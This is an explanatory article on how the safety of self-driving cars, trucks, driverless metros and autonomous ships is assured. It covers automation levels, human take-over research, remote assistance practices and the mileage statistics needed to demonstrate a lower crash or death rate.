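# Self-driving cars, trucks, ships and metros: how their safety is assured

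## Where vehicles drive themselves, and why no one can check each decision

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck, train or ship driven by a computer. The computer senses the surroundings, sets a speed and (except on rails) a path, and operates the controls. Metro trains have run this way since the 1980s. Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat began carrying the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and driverless heavy trucks began operating in Texas in 2025. Self-driving ships are mostly still in trials.

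Safety assurance means establishing, with evidence, that a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to use. For human drivers, most countries rely on a licence test, traffic law and liability after a crash. Those tools are poorly suited to software, because one program can drive thousands of vehicles at once and a single fault can be in all of them. On the road, the software also acts too fast for a person to approve each action in advance.

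### Who is driving: the scales of automation

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts road vehicles into six levels in its standard J3016. At Level 0 the driver does everything, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards the computer does all the driving while it is engaged, and the standard calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 car still needs someone in the seat who can take over on request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, so it needs no one ready to take over. A Level 5 car could do the same on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage, but nobody has built one.

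Level 2 and Level 4 cars can look identical. Tesla sells a Level 2 product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). It also runs a much smaller taxi service with nobody at the wheel, partly using the same Model Y. A good record for the supervised product is weak evidence that the taxi service is safe, because the supervised product has a driver to correct its mistakes.

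A Level 4 system works only within its operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. A domain can shrink as well as grow. Until November 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carried passengers on freeways in five of its markets. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving in the state after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, including those outside California, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Rides on surface streets continued.

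When a vehicle cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that usually means stopping in a safe place. The driverless trucks of the American company Aurora pull over by themselves and resume the trip when they can, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. What counts as a safe place varies a good deal. A car that stops in a live freeway lane is stable but still in danger. A stopped train may leave its passengers in a tunnel beside an electrified rail, an objection the president of the US Transport Workers Union raised in KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*. A ship that stops its engines still drifts with the wind and current.

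Metros have their own scale, the grades of automation (GoA). At GoA0 a driver runs the train by sight. At GoA1 the driver still drives, but equipment stops a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. This is called train protection, and all the higher grades depend on it. At GoA2 a computer drives between stations while a driver in the cab works the doors and deals with problems. At GoA3 that employee is elsewhere on the train instead of in the cab, and at GoA4 trains run with no staff on board. Washington's Metro, a GoA2 system, opened 50 years ago with automated features. It switched them off after a fatal crash in 2009, then restored them on its Red Line in 2024 and on its other lines in 2025. KSL reported that Red Line trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033 under a plan of nearly $1 billion that Metro's board backed in April 2026.

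The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) sets out. At Degree One, seafarers are on board and automated systems support their decisions. At Degree Two, people operate the ship from elsewhere, but seafarers are still available on board. At Degree Three, the ship is controlled remotely and has no crew. At Degree Four, the ship's own systems determine what it does.

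These scales measure different things. The road levels depend on who must watch the road, the metro grades depend largely on where the staff are, and the ship degrees mix the two. A Degree Three ship may therefore have nobody aboard while a person on shore makes every decision. On the road, that would be remote driving and would not count as automation. The scales roughly agree only at the top, where a Level 4 taxi with no one in the front seat, a GoA4 train and a Degree Four ship all move without a person at the controls, on board or remotely.

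### How a driverless car works

A driverless car repeats the same cycle several times a second. Its sensors are cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception software turns their signals into a list of objects (a cyclist, a parked van, a red traffic light), each with a position and, if it moves, a velocity. Prediction software estimates where the moving objects may go over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner compares candidate paths for the car itself, weighing collision risk, traffic rules and comfort, and selects one. Control software converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. For perception and prediction, engineers train neural networks on large amounts of recorded driving instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Control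 is mostly conventional engineering. Planning used to consist largely of hand-written rules and scoring formulas, but this has been changing. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai gives its driving model basic skills by pre-training and then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly drives through simulated traffic and adjusts to the results, according to the company's stock-exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its competitor WeRide supplies carmakers with an end-to-end system for private cars, in which a single network handles the stages that other systems keep separate, according to WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

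The learned parts of a vehicle's software are harder to assure than the hand-written rules. An inspector can read a rule to find out why the car braked. A trained network consists of many millions of numbers, no single one of which represents "cyclist", so an inspector has to judge it mainly by how it behaves.

### How many there are

The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 8,000 robotaxis in more than two dozen large cities in China and the United States at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the news agency AFP. AFP also reported the IEA's forecast of between 700,000 and three million vehicles in 2035. The 2025 count is already out of date. By the autumn of 2026, Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together had about 9,000 robotaxis, a total that includes some in other countries but excludes Tesla's and Baidu's fleets.

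Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), it served 15 American cities at the end of October 2026 and gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that it had roughly 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by that date. Both figures come from a Semafor report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the plan is not a public commitment.

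The most useful measure of exposure is distance. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had logged 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and just under 9 million in Atlanta. Despite the name, many of those miles had no rider either. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Using the state regulator's data, Hubbard found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) that nearly half the miles the company drives there carry no passenger. A ride count leaves those miles out, but they belong in the safety record because an empty car can still hit someone.

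Tesla's numbers need more care. On 10 November 2026 the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,302 Teslas and 1,297 Waymos, the first time Tesla had led. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) points out that the register lists the vehicles a company may run, whether or not they are carrying anyone. Nationwide, Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles a week in late October, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla's own safety report gave 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October, two thirds of them in Austin. It left out the Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still carry a safety driver, as TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous miles". If both figures counted the same thing, the total would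 have more than tripled in about six weeks. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether the new figure includes supervised driving. It probably includes something the October figure left out.

A third American company, Amazon's Zoox, uses a vehicle of its own design with no steering wheel. Its service opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and is much smaller than Waymo's.

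Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, has the longest record in China. Baidu (2026) reported in November that the service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and had covered more than 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles), including 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. These are "autonomous kilometres", and the release does not separate those driven with a safety operator on board from those driven without one, so the total is not comparable with Waymo's similar total of rider-only miles. Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Its total of some 4,100 driverless vehicles also includes buses and street sweepers.

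Driverless trucks have covered far less distance than driverless cars. Lockridge reports that Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and that its network had grown to ten routes across the southern United States. That mileage is less than a six-hundredth of Waymo's at the same date. On some trips an employee rides in the back seat to help with breakdowns but takes no part in the driving.

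Driverless metros are the oldest of these systems and the most ordinary in daily use. The Israeli news site ynet reports that they cover 2,279 kilometres of line in 60 cities, about 11 per cent of all metro networks, up from 13 cities in 2000. It gives no source for these figures, but they fit the trend. The public transport association UITP counted 1,026 kilometres, on 64 lines in 42 cities, in 2018. The United States has very little driverless metro line. Honolulu's elevated line, which will be 19 miles long when complete, is the country's most extensive.

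Few ships are autonomous, and most of those still have people on board. The best-known, the Norwegian electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*, began commercial service in 2022 with a crew. The IMO's MASS Code, in effect on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026, is the first set of international rules for such ships. Morgan expects crewed vessels to keep dominating commercial shipping for the foreseeable future.

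### The time available to a human being

A person can check what these machines are about to do only if the decision can wait long enough, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long it can wait. A vehicle at speed $v$ travels a distance $vt$ during a reaction time $t$, before the brakes come on, and then a further $v^2/2a$ while stopping at a deceleration of $a$. The table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a usual figure for an alert driver, and decelerations of 7 metres per second squared for a car on a dry road, 4 for a loaded truck and 1 for a metro train, which cannot brake much harder without throwing standing passengers over. For the ship, it uses the IMO's general limit for an emergency stop, 15 ship lengths, and assumes a length of 300 metres.

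| Vehicle | Speed | Distance in 1.5 seconds | Further distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a city | 11 m/s (25 mph) | 17 m | 9 m |
| Car on a freeway | 30 m/s (67 mph) | 45 m | 64 m |
| Loaded truck on a freeway | 30 m/s (67 mph) | 45 m | 112 m |
| Metro train | 22 m/s (50 mph) | 33 m | 242 m |
| Large ship | 10 m/s (20 knots) | 15 m | up to 4,500 m |

In the city, where robotaxis do most of their driving, a car covers about two thirds of its stopping distance before a human driver reacts. On the freeway, it travels 45 metres before an alert driver touches the brake. If software began to brake after 0.3 seconds, a plausible figure, the car would travel only 9 metres first. Software that replans ten times a second would produce fifteen plans in the 1.5 seconds a person needs to respond to the first. Someone watching by video from an office would respond even later, because of the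 delay in receiving the picture and sending a command back.

There are also too many decisions for people to review. A car that makes ten plans a second produces 36,000 an hour, and 2,000 such cars produce 72 million. This is why robotaxi companies use remote assistance rather than remote driving. Remote staff answer queries from a vehicle or suggest a path, typically when it has slowed or stopped and can wait, while the car continues to control its own steering and braking.

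Some driving mistakes, however, develop more slowly. Potter reports that on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. A row of cones is usually visible from some way off, so a person watching one of those cars might well have had time to intervene. But watching thousands of cars that closely would take about as many people as the drivers they replace. Reaction time is therefore the hard limit on human checking, and for slower errors the cost of employing people to watch constantly is another.

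For a metro train, a faster driver would help little, because reaction time accounts for only an eighth of the stopping distance. A train at 50 miles an hour needs more than 240 metres to stop, and nobody can see that far in a curving tunnel. Railways therefore decided long ago that a train may enter a stretch of track only when the signalling system has established that the track is clear. Mor Caspi, who heads a smart-transport institute at Tel Aviv University, told ynet that a metro has fewer degrees of freedom than a car because it runs on a separate track supervised by a control room, while a car must respond to a pedestrian or cyclist who suddenly enters the road. Most of the checking happens before the train arrives, so the onboard computer has few decisions left to make.

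Crews at sea have time to decide how to avoid a collision. Two ships approaching head-on at 20 knots each close at 40 knots, or 40 nautical miles an hour, so from six nautical miles apart they would meet in nine minutes. Large ships turn slowly and take miles to stop, so their crews cannot use all of that time to decide. If both ships must begin turning by the time they are two miles apart, the crews have six minutes. That is long enough to study the radar, call the other ship by radio and wake the captain. During a delay of 1.5 seconds, each ship travels about 15 metres, a small fraction of its length.

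A human supervisor is limited by reaction time on the road and by attention and communication at sea. At sea, someone has to be watching even after hours in which nothing has happened, the link between ship and shore has to hold, and the other crew's intentions have to be clear. The MASS Code reflects this by keeping a designated master for every ship, on board or ashore, and requiring, as Morgan stresses, that this person have a real ability to intervene. That requirement is sensible when the master has six minutes to act, but it would be meaningless for a car about to hit a child, because a supervisor would not have time to react.

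### Before, during and after

If nobody can approve the decisions one by one, assurance has to sit somewhere else, and there are three places for it.

Before deployment, the developer can test the system on tracks, in simulation and on public roads, and assemble the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aurora completed one before its first driverless trip. According to AFP, the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted in 2026 and expects to take effect in January 2027, require manufacturers to supply evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk" and to have their safety management audited. Such evidence covers only the situations someone thought to test and the software that existed at the time.

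A vehicle's decisions can also be checked while it runs by a runtime checker, a separate and simpler system that can veto or override the main driving software as fast as that software acts. Train protection is the oldest example. Amit Livni, an executive at a company bidding for work on Tel Aviv's metro, told ynet that for certain situations the designers dictate the response in advance, and the computer has no discretion and must stop the train. How well this works depends on how complete the list of situations is and how accurately the sensors detect them, both of which are harder to get right on a street than in a tunnel.

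The remaining evidence comes afterwards, from crash reports, data recorders, investigations and recalls. Waymo's published crash rates are far below those of human drivers, but the company calls these statistics a retrospective validation and says it judges readiness by its safety case. Evidence from the road is valuable because it describes real traffic, including whatever the designers failed to imagine. It can also lead within days to changes in what a fleet may do, as happened on California's freeways, but only after the cars had driven into the work zones.

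## Experiments on people who supervise automated driving

Many vehicles that steer themselves still depend on a person to catch their mistakes. Drivers using Level 2 assistance do this, as do employees behind the wheel of test cars. In a Level 3 car, the person may look away but has to take over on request. Long before self-driving cars existed, psychologists were asking whether people can do this kind of work.

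### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes the classic argument for doubt. It is mainly about process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to do the rest, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Manual skill fades without practice, so a once expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

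Attention fades much faster than skill. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. People who take over from automation also need to understand what the system is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

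These problems get worse as the automation improves, because people supervising a system that rarely fails get less practice and have less reason to watch it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge argued that engineers should provide a reliable automatic response rather than rely on people, and that if they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

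*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises this tradition from within the field. It argues that specialists treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control, even though few of their own remedies would work without it. That seems right for a person working out how to get a stopped car past a blocked street, but it is much less help to a driver at motorway speed who has two seconds to act.

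### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers use driving simulators to measure how quickly people take over from an automated car. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a mock-up of a car that drives itself along a simulated road, often while reading or using a phone. Then a hazard appears, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane, and the volunteer gets an alert to take over. The take-over time runs from the alert (or from the hazard's appearance, if there is no alert) until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button. A common threshold for counting a response as steering or braking is a 2-degree turn of the wheel or a brake pedal pressed a tenth of the way down.

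Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition. The mean of these was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. To isolate causes, the researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
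|---|---|
| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, against no other task | +0.29 s |
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s |
| Second take-over, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Any take-over alert, against none | −0.58 s |
| Alert by sound, against a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

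The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of holding something is better established. It is partly mechanical, because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing the alert and working out what it means.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they are given more time. In one experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues think drivers use the spare time to check the mirrors and settle into the seat, which is sensible. A short take-over time can be a bad sign, because short times come mostly from emergencies, and in several studies hurried drivers braked or swerved dangerously. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers more time by building longer-range sensors, instead of designing better alarms.

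Take-over time in these experiments ends at the driver's first action, which can come before the driver has understood the scene. The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists the time available, practice, silent failures and handheld tasks as the significant influences on take-over time. It lists more influences on the quality of driving afterwards, including trust in the system, fatigue and alcohol. This suggests that a tired driver may grab the wheel about as fast as a rested one and then drive worse. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily. Steady steering is only a rough proxy for understanding, but 40 seconds is much longer than a take-over time of 3 seconds.

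The 2.72 seconds may not apply to real roads. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may respond more slowly than they would in real danger. Other features of the studies make drivers look faster than they are. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same volunteers went through more than one condition, and practice alone shortens response times by about a second. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, even though they would have crashed. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot be used to determine how much warning is enough.

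Laboratory experiments differ from everyday driving most in their length. A volunteer expects something to happen before the session ends, while a car owner may go months without once having to intervene. No experiment that fits into an afternoon can reproduce the effect of those months on a person's attention.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations (2020) adopted its first international rules for Level 3 cars in June 2020, covering speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

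When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", which combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and the car keeps driving. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may not begin until at least ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. It then needs about another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre.

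Ten seconds is nearly four times the average take-over time. It is also consistent with two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise. According to one, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. But 10 seconds is much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers took to steady their steering.

The rule requires the car to go on driving for at least ten seconds while it waits for the driver to respond, but it does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' warning of a hazard. If a load falls off a truck ahead, the demand starts only when the sensors detect the load, and if a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. For the fastest failures, the regulation therefore relies on an automatic response, much as Bainbridge recommended.

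The regulation also distinguishes touching the wheel from paying attention. The car must monitor the driver throughout and treat them as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of the controls. Taking hold of the wheel after a transition demand does not switch the system off until the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that their gaze is on the road or the mirrors. A driver can still look at the road without taking it in, which a camera cannot easily detect.

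None of this applies to driver assistance systems, which the United Nations regulates separately under Regulation 171. Because the driver is always responsible, there is in principle nothing to hand over, and a warning may come very late or not at all.

### Drivers who use assistance every day

Studies on real roads cover longer periods than the simulator studies, but under less controlled conditions. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, ran a trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 20 volunteers drove cars with driver assistance for a month. It reported in 2020 that drivers whose cars controlled both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to look disengaged at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small, but Bainbridge's argument predicts this trend. In 2024 the institute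 examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

The largest body of evidence on inattentive drivers comes from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2021 it began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported its early findings that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash. Where there was video, the emergency vehicle should have been visible for an average of eight seconds before the crash. Bainbridge had described the same problem in control rooms, where managers made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

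NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers the 956 crashes the agency had reviewed by the end of its investigation. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including ten seconds or more in 19. In 82 per cent of the 135 impacts for which investigators could reconstruct the driver's actions, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second. The drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

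NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design as well as the drivers. The system monitored drivers weakly but could be used in a wide range of conditions, a mismatch that made Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers NHTSA compared. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off when a driver corrected it, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model it had built with the system. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked (The Washington Times, 2024).

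These figures cover only crashes, not cases where a driver noticed the fire engine and braked, so they cannot show how often attention lapses or whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the crash rate uncertain. The figures do show that a driver who is not looking can miss a hazard that is in clear view for ten seconds. In a simulator an alarm goes off, but most of these drivers would have had to notice the hazard unprompted.

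Paid supervisors make mistakes too. An Uber test driver was not watching the road when the company's experimental car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2024, New Zealand's navy lost a ship whose crew had not realised that the autopilot was engaged.

A crash in China raised the opposite problem, because the driver reacted quickly but still had too little time. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing the three students on board. It had been travelling at 116 km/h in its assisted mode, according to the company's account in CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi discloses logs after SU7’s fatal crash that killed 3 students* (2025). The vehicle's log, as reported by Carscoops, shows that the system warned of an obstacle and began to brake at 22:44:24. One second later the driver had taken over, turned the wheel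 22 degrees left and pressed the brake to 31 per cent. A second after that the brake was at 38 per cent. The car was still doing 97 km/h when it struck the barrier.

Accounts differ on how much time the driver had. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the impact no more than three seconds after the warning, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts it three seconds after the driver took over. A car braking fully from 116 km/h needs roughly 75 metres to stop on a dry road. The driver had about 60 metres left by TechNode's timing, which was too little to stop. KrASIA's timing leaves nearly 90 metres, in which an immediate emergency stop might just have succeeded.

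Either way, this driver responded in about a second, far faster than the average volunteer in a simulator. The driver may have been inattentive earlier, since Fortune (2025) reported that the car had issued alerts because the driver did not seem to be holding the wheel. The assistance had been on for less than 20 minutes, which is shorter than Bainbridge's half-hour. TechNode notes that Chinese government guidelines from the previous September had suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. After the crash, Chinese regulators moved to finalise stricter rules for driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

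### How remote assistance works

A driverless taxi or truck has nobody on board to take over, but remote staff still support it. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what their remote staff do. His office published the replies together, beginning with *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). They are the fullest public description of the work.

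The vehicle normally starts the process by sending a request when its software encounters something ambiguous, such as an odd road closure. According to Waymo's letter, the car may do this even when it could confidently proceed, and the request goes to any available agent with the right certification. Agents do not watch particular cars between requests. A Motional car usually stops or slows to a crawl before sending a description of the situation and a proposed plan.

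The agent sees the scene through the vehicle's outside cameras and other sensors. At Zoox, the display also shows the car's planned next move. The agent then answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path. Some tasks are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin clean. The driving software checks any suggested path against what the sensors currently detect, and it can delay or reject the suggestion. If no answer comes or the connection fails, the vehicle is meant to stop safely on its own.

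Waymo says the average time between a car's request and an agent's answer is "a matter of seconds". Transmission takes very little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The agent spends the rest of the time looking at an unfamiliar street and deciding how to answer. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves most requests itself before the agent replies.

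This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem, since nobody has to watch a screen on which nothing happens. It doesn't solve the problem of understanding, because the agent joins a scene partway through, with none of the preparation that Bainbridge's plant operators had, and may move to another car within a minute.

### Advice or dependence

The companies say that their remote staff advise and never drive, and for most of them that appears to be accurate. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Zoox told the senator that their agents cannot steer or brake a vehicle, and Nuro said that its agents do not drive directly. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla is the clear exception, because its staff can drive a car remotely. Tesla wrote that, as a last resort, they can take direct control of a car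 that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph.

The critics are more concerned with how often the cars need help than with who is driving. The main finding of *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often this happens. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about performance. Motional did disclose that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This shows that the car has improved at one task, but not how much help it needs, because the total number of interactions is unknown.

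Waymo has too few agents to supervise every ride continuously. In February it had about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That amounts to about 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, even if no agent is ever idle. But according to Waymo's letter, a typical exchange lasts only seconds, so two minutes would be enough for several requests on every ride. The staffing figures therefore don't show whether the cars need help rarely or often.

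An older claim weakly suggests heavier use. In the letter that opened the inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, while the company had disclosed only 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The office called the discrepancy unexplained, but the two numbers may well count different things.

Markey also objects to where the agents work. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Senate hearing revealed about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the longer transmission delay dangerous and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving unsafe. That research concerns people steering a car in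 real time, and the senator's staff concede that nobody has established what delay would make advice unsafe. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference when an agent needs several seconds to think.

The strongest objection concerns the last safeguard, the software's ability to reject bad advice. All seven companies rely on it, yet in Austin a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. When the software requests help because it cannot interpret a scene, it is poorly equipped to judge whether the reply is correct. It can reject a path with a cyclist in it, but it may be unable to detect independently that a bus is loading children. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill that would set standards for remote agents' location and qualifications and for transmission delay, and would require the companies to report on their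 use of agents.

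## How many miles would show that a vehicle is safe

If a supervisor cannot catch every mistake, another way to judge a vehicle's safety is to count its crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers. This works well for minor crashes but badly for deaths, because deaths are rare. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or about one death every 92 million miles. A million miles without a death is therefore almost no evidence about a car's death rate.

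### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has the same small probability $r$ of a death in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it covers $n$ miles without a death is $(1-r)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-rn}$ when $r$ is small. The longer the record, the harder it is to put down to luck. Once the chance has fallen to 5 per cent, a statistician would say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $r$. Solving $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives

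$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The car has to cover about three times the average distance between events without having one.

The best-known use of this rule is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), from the American policy research institute RAND. It applies the rule to the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and gets 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 99 per cent confidence the requirement rises to about 420 million miles.

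The 95 per cent means that a car no safer than a human driver would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Safer cars would often fail too. A car twice as safe as a human driver can expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

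### When people die, or the improvement is small

A death does not prove that a car is worse than a human driver, but it does lengthen the test. After $k$ deaths, the mileage has to be long enough that a car with the human death rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of $k$ deaths or fewer. For the RAND benchmark, that gives:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
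| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 per cent below that of human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by six or seven through chance alone, so a gap of 11 is only just statistically significant, and half the time chance would make the gap too small to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, during which about 99 people would die. For a 5 per cent improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would need to drive 215 billion miles.

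Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate close to the human one, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
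| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that a vehicle was safe before release by test driving alone, and would also need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles can settle

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles exceed every figure in the table for injuries and crashes. Waymo also reports about 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, a much larger reduction than 20 per cent, and larger differences take fewer miles to detect. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the reduction. Any remaining doubt is about whether the comparison with human drivers is fair, which more miles cannot resolve.

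For deaths, the total falls just short of 275 million miles, but coming close to that figure proves little. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would average about three deaths over that distance. It would have none about 5 per cent of the time, and one or none about 21 per cent of the time, so even a single death would leave it unclear whether the fleet was safer than the average driver. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It groups them with serious injuries and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths alone.

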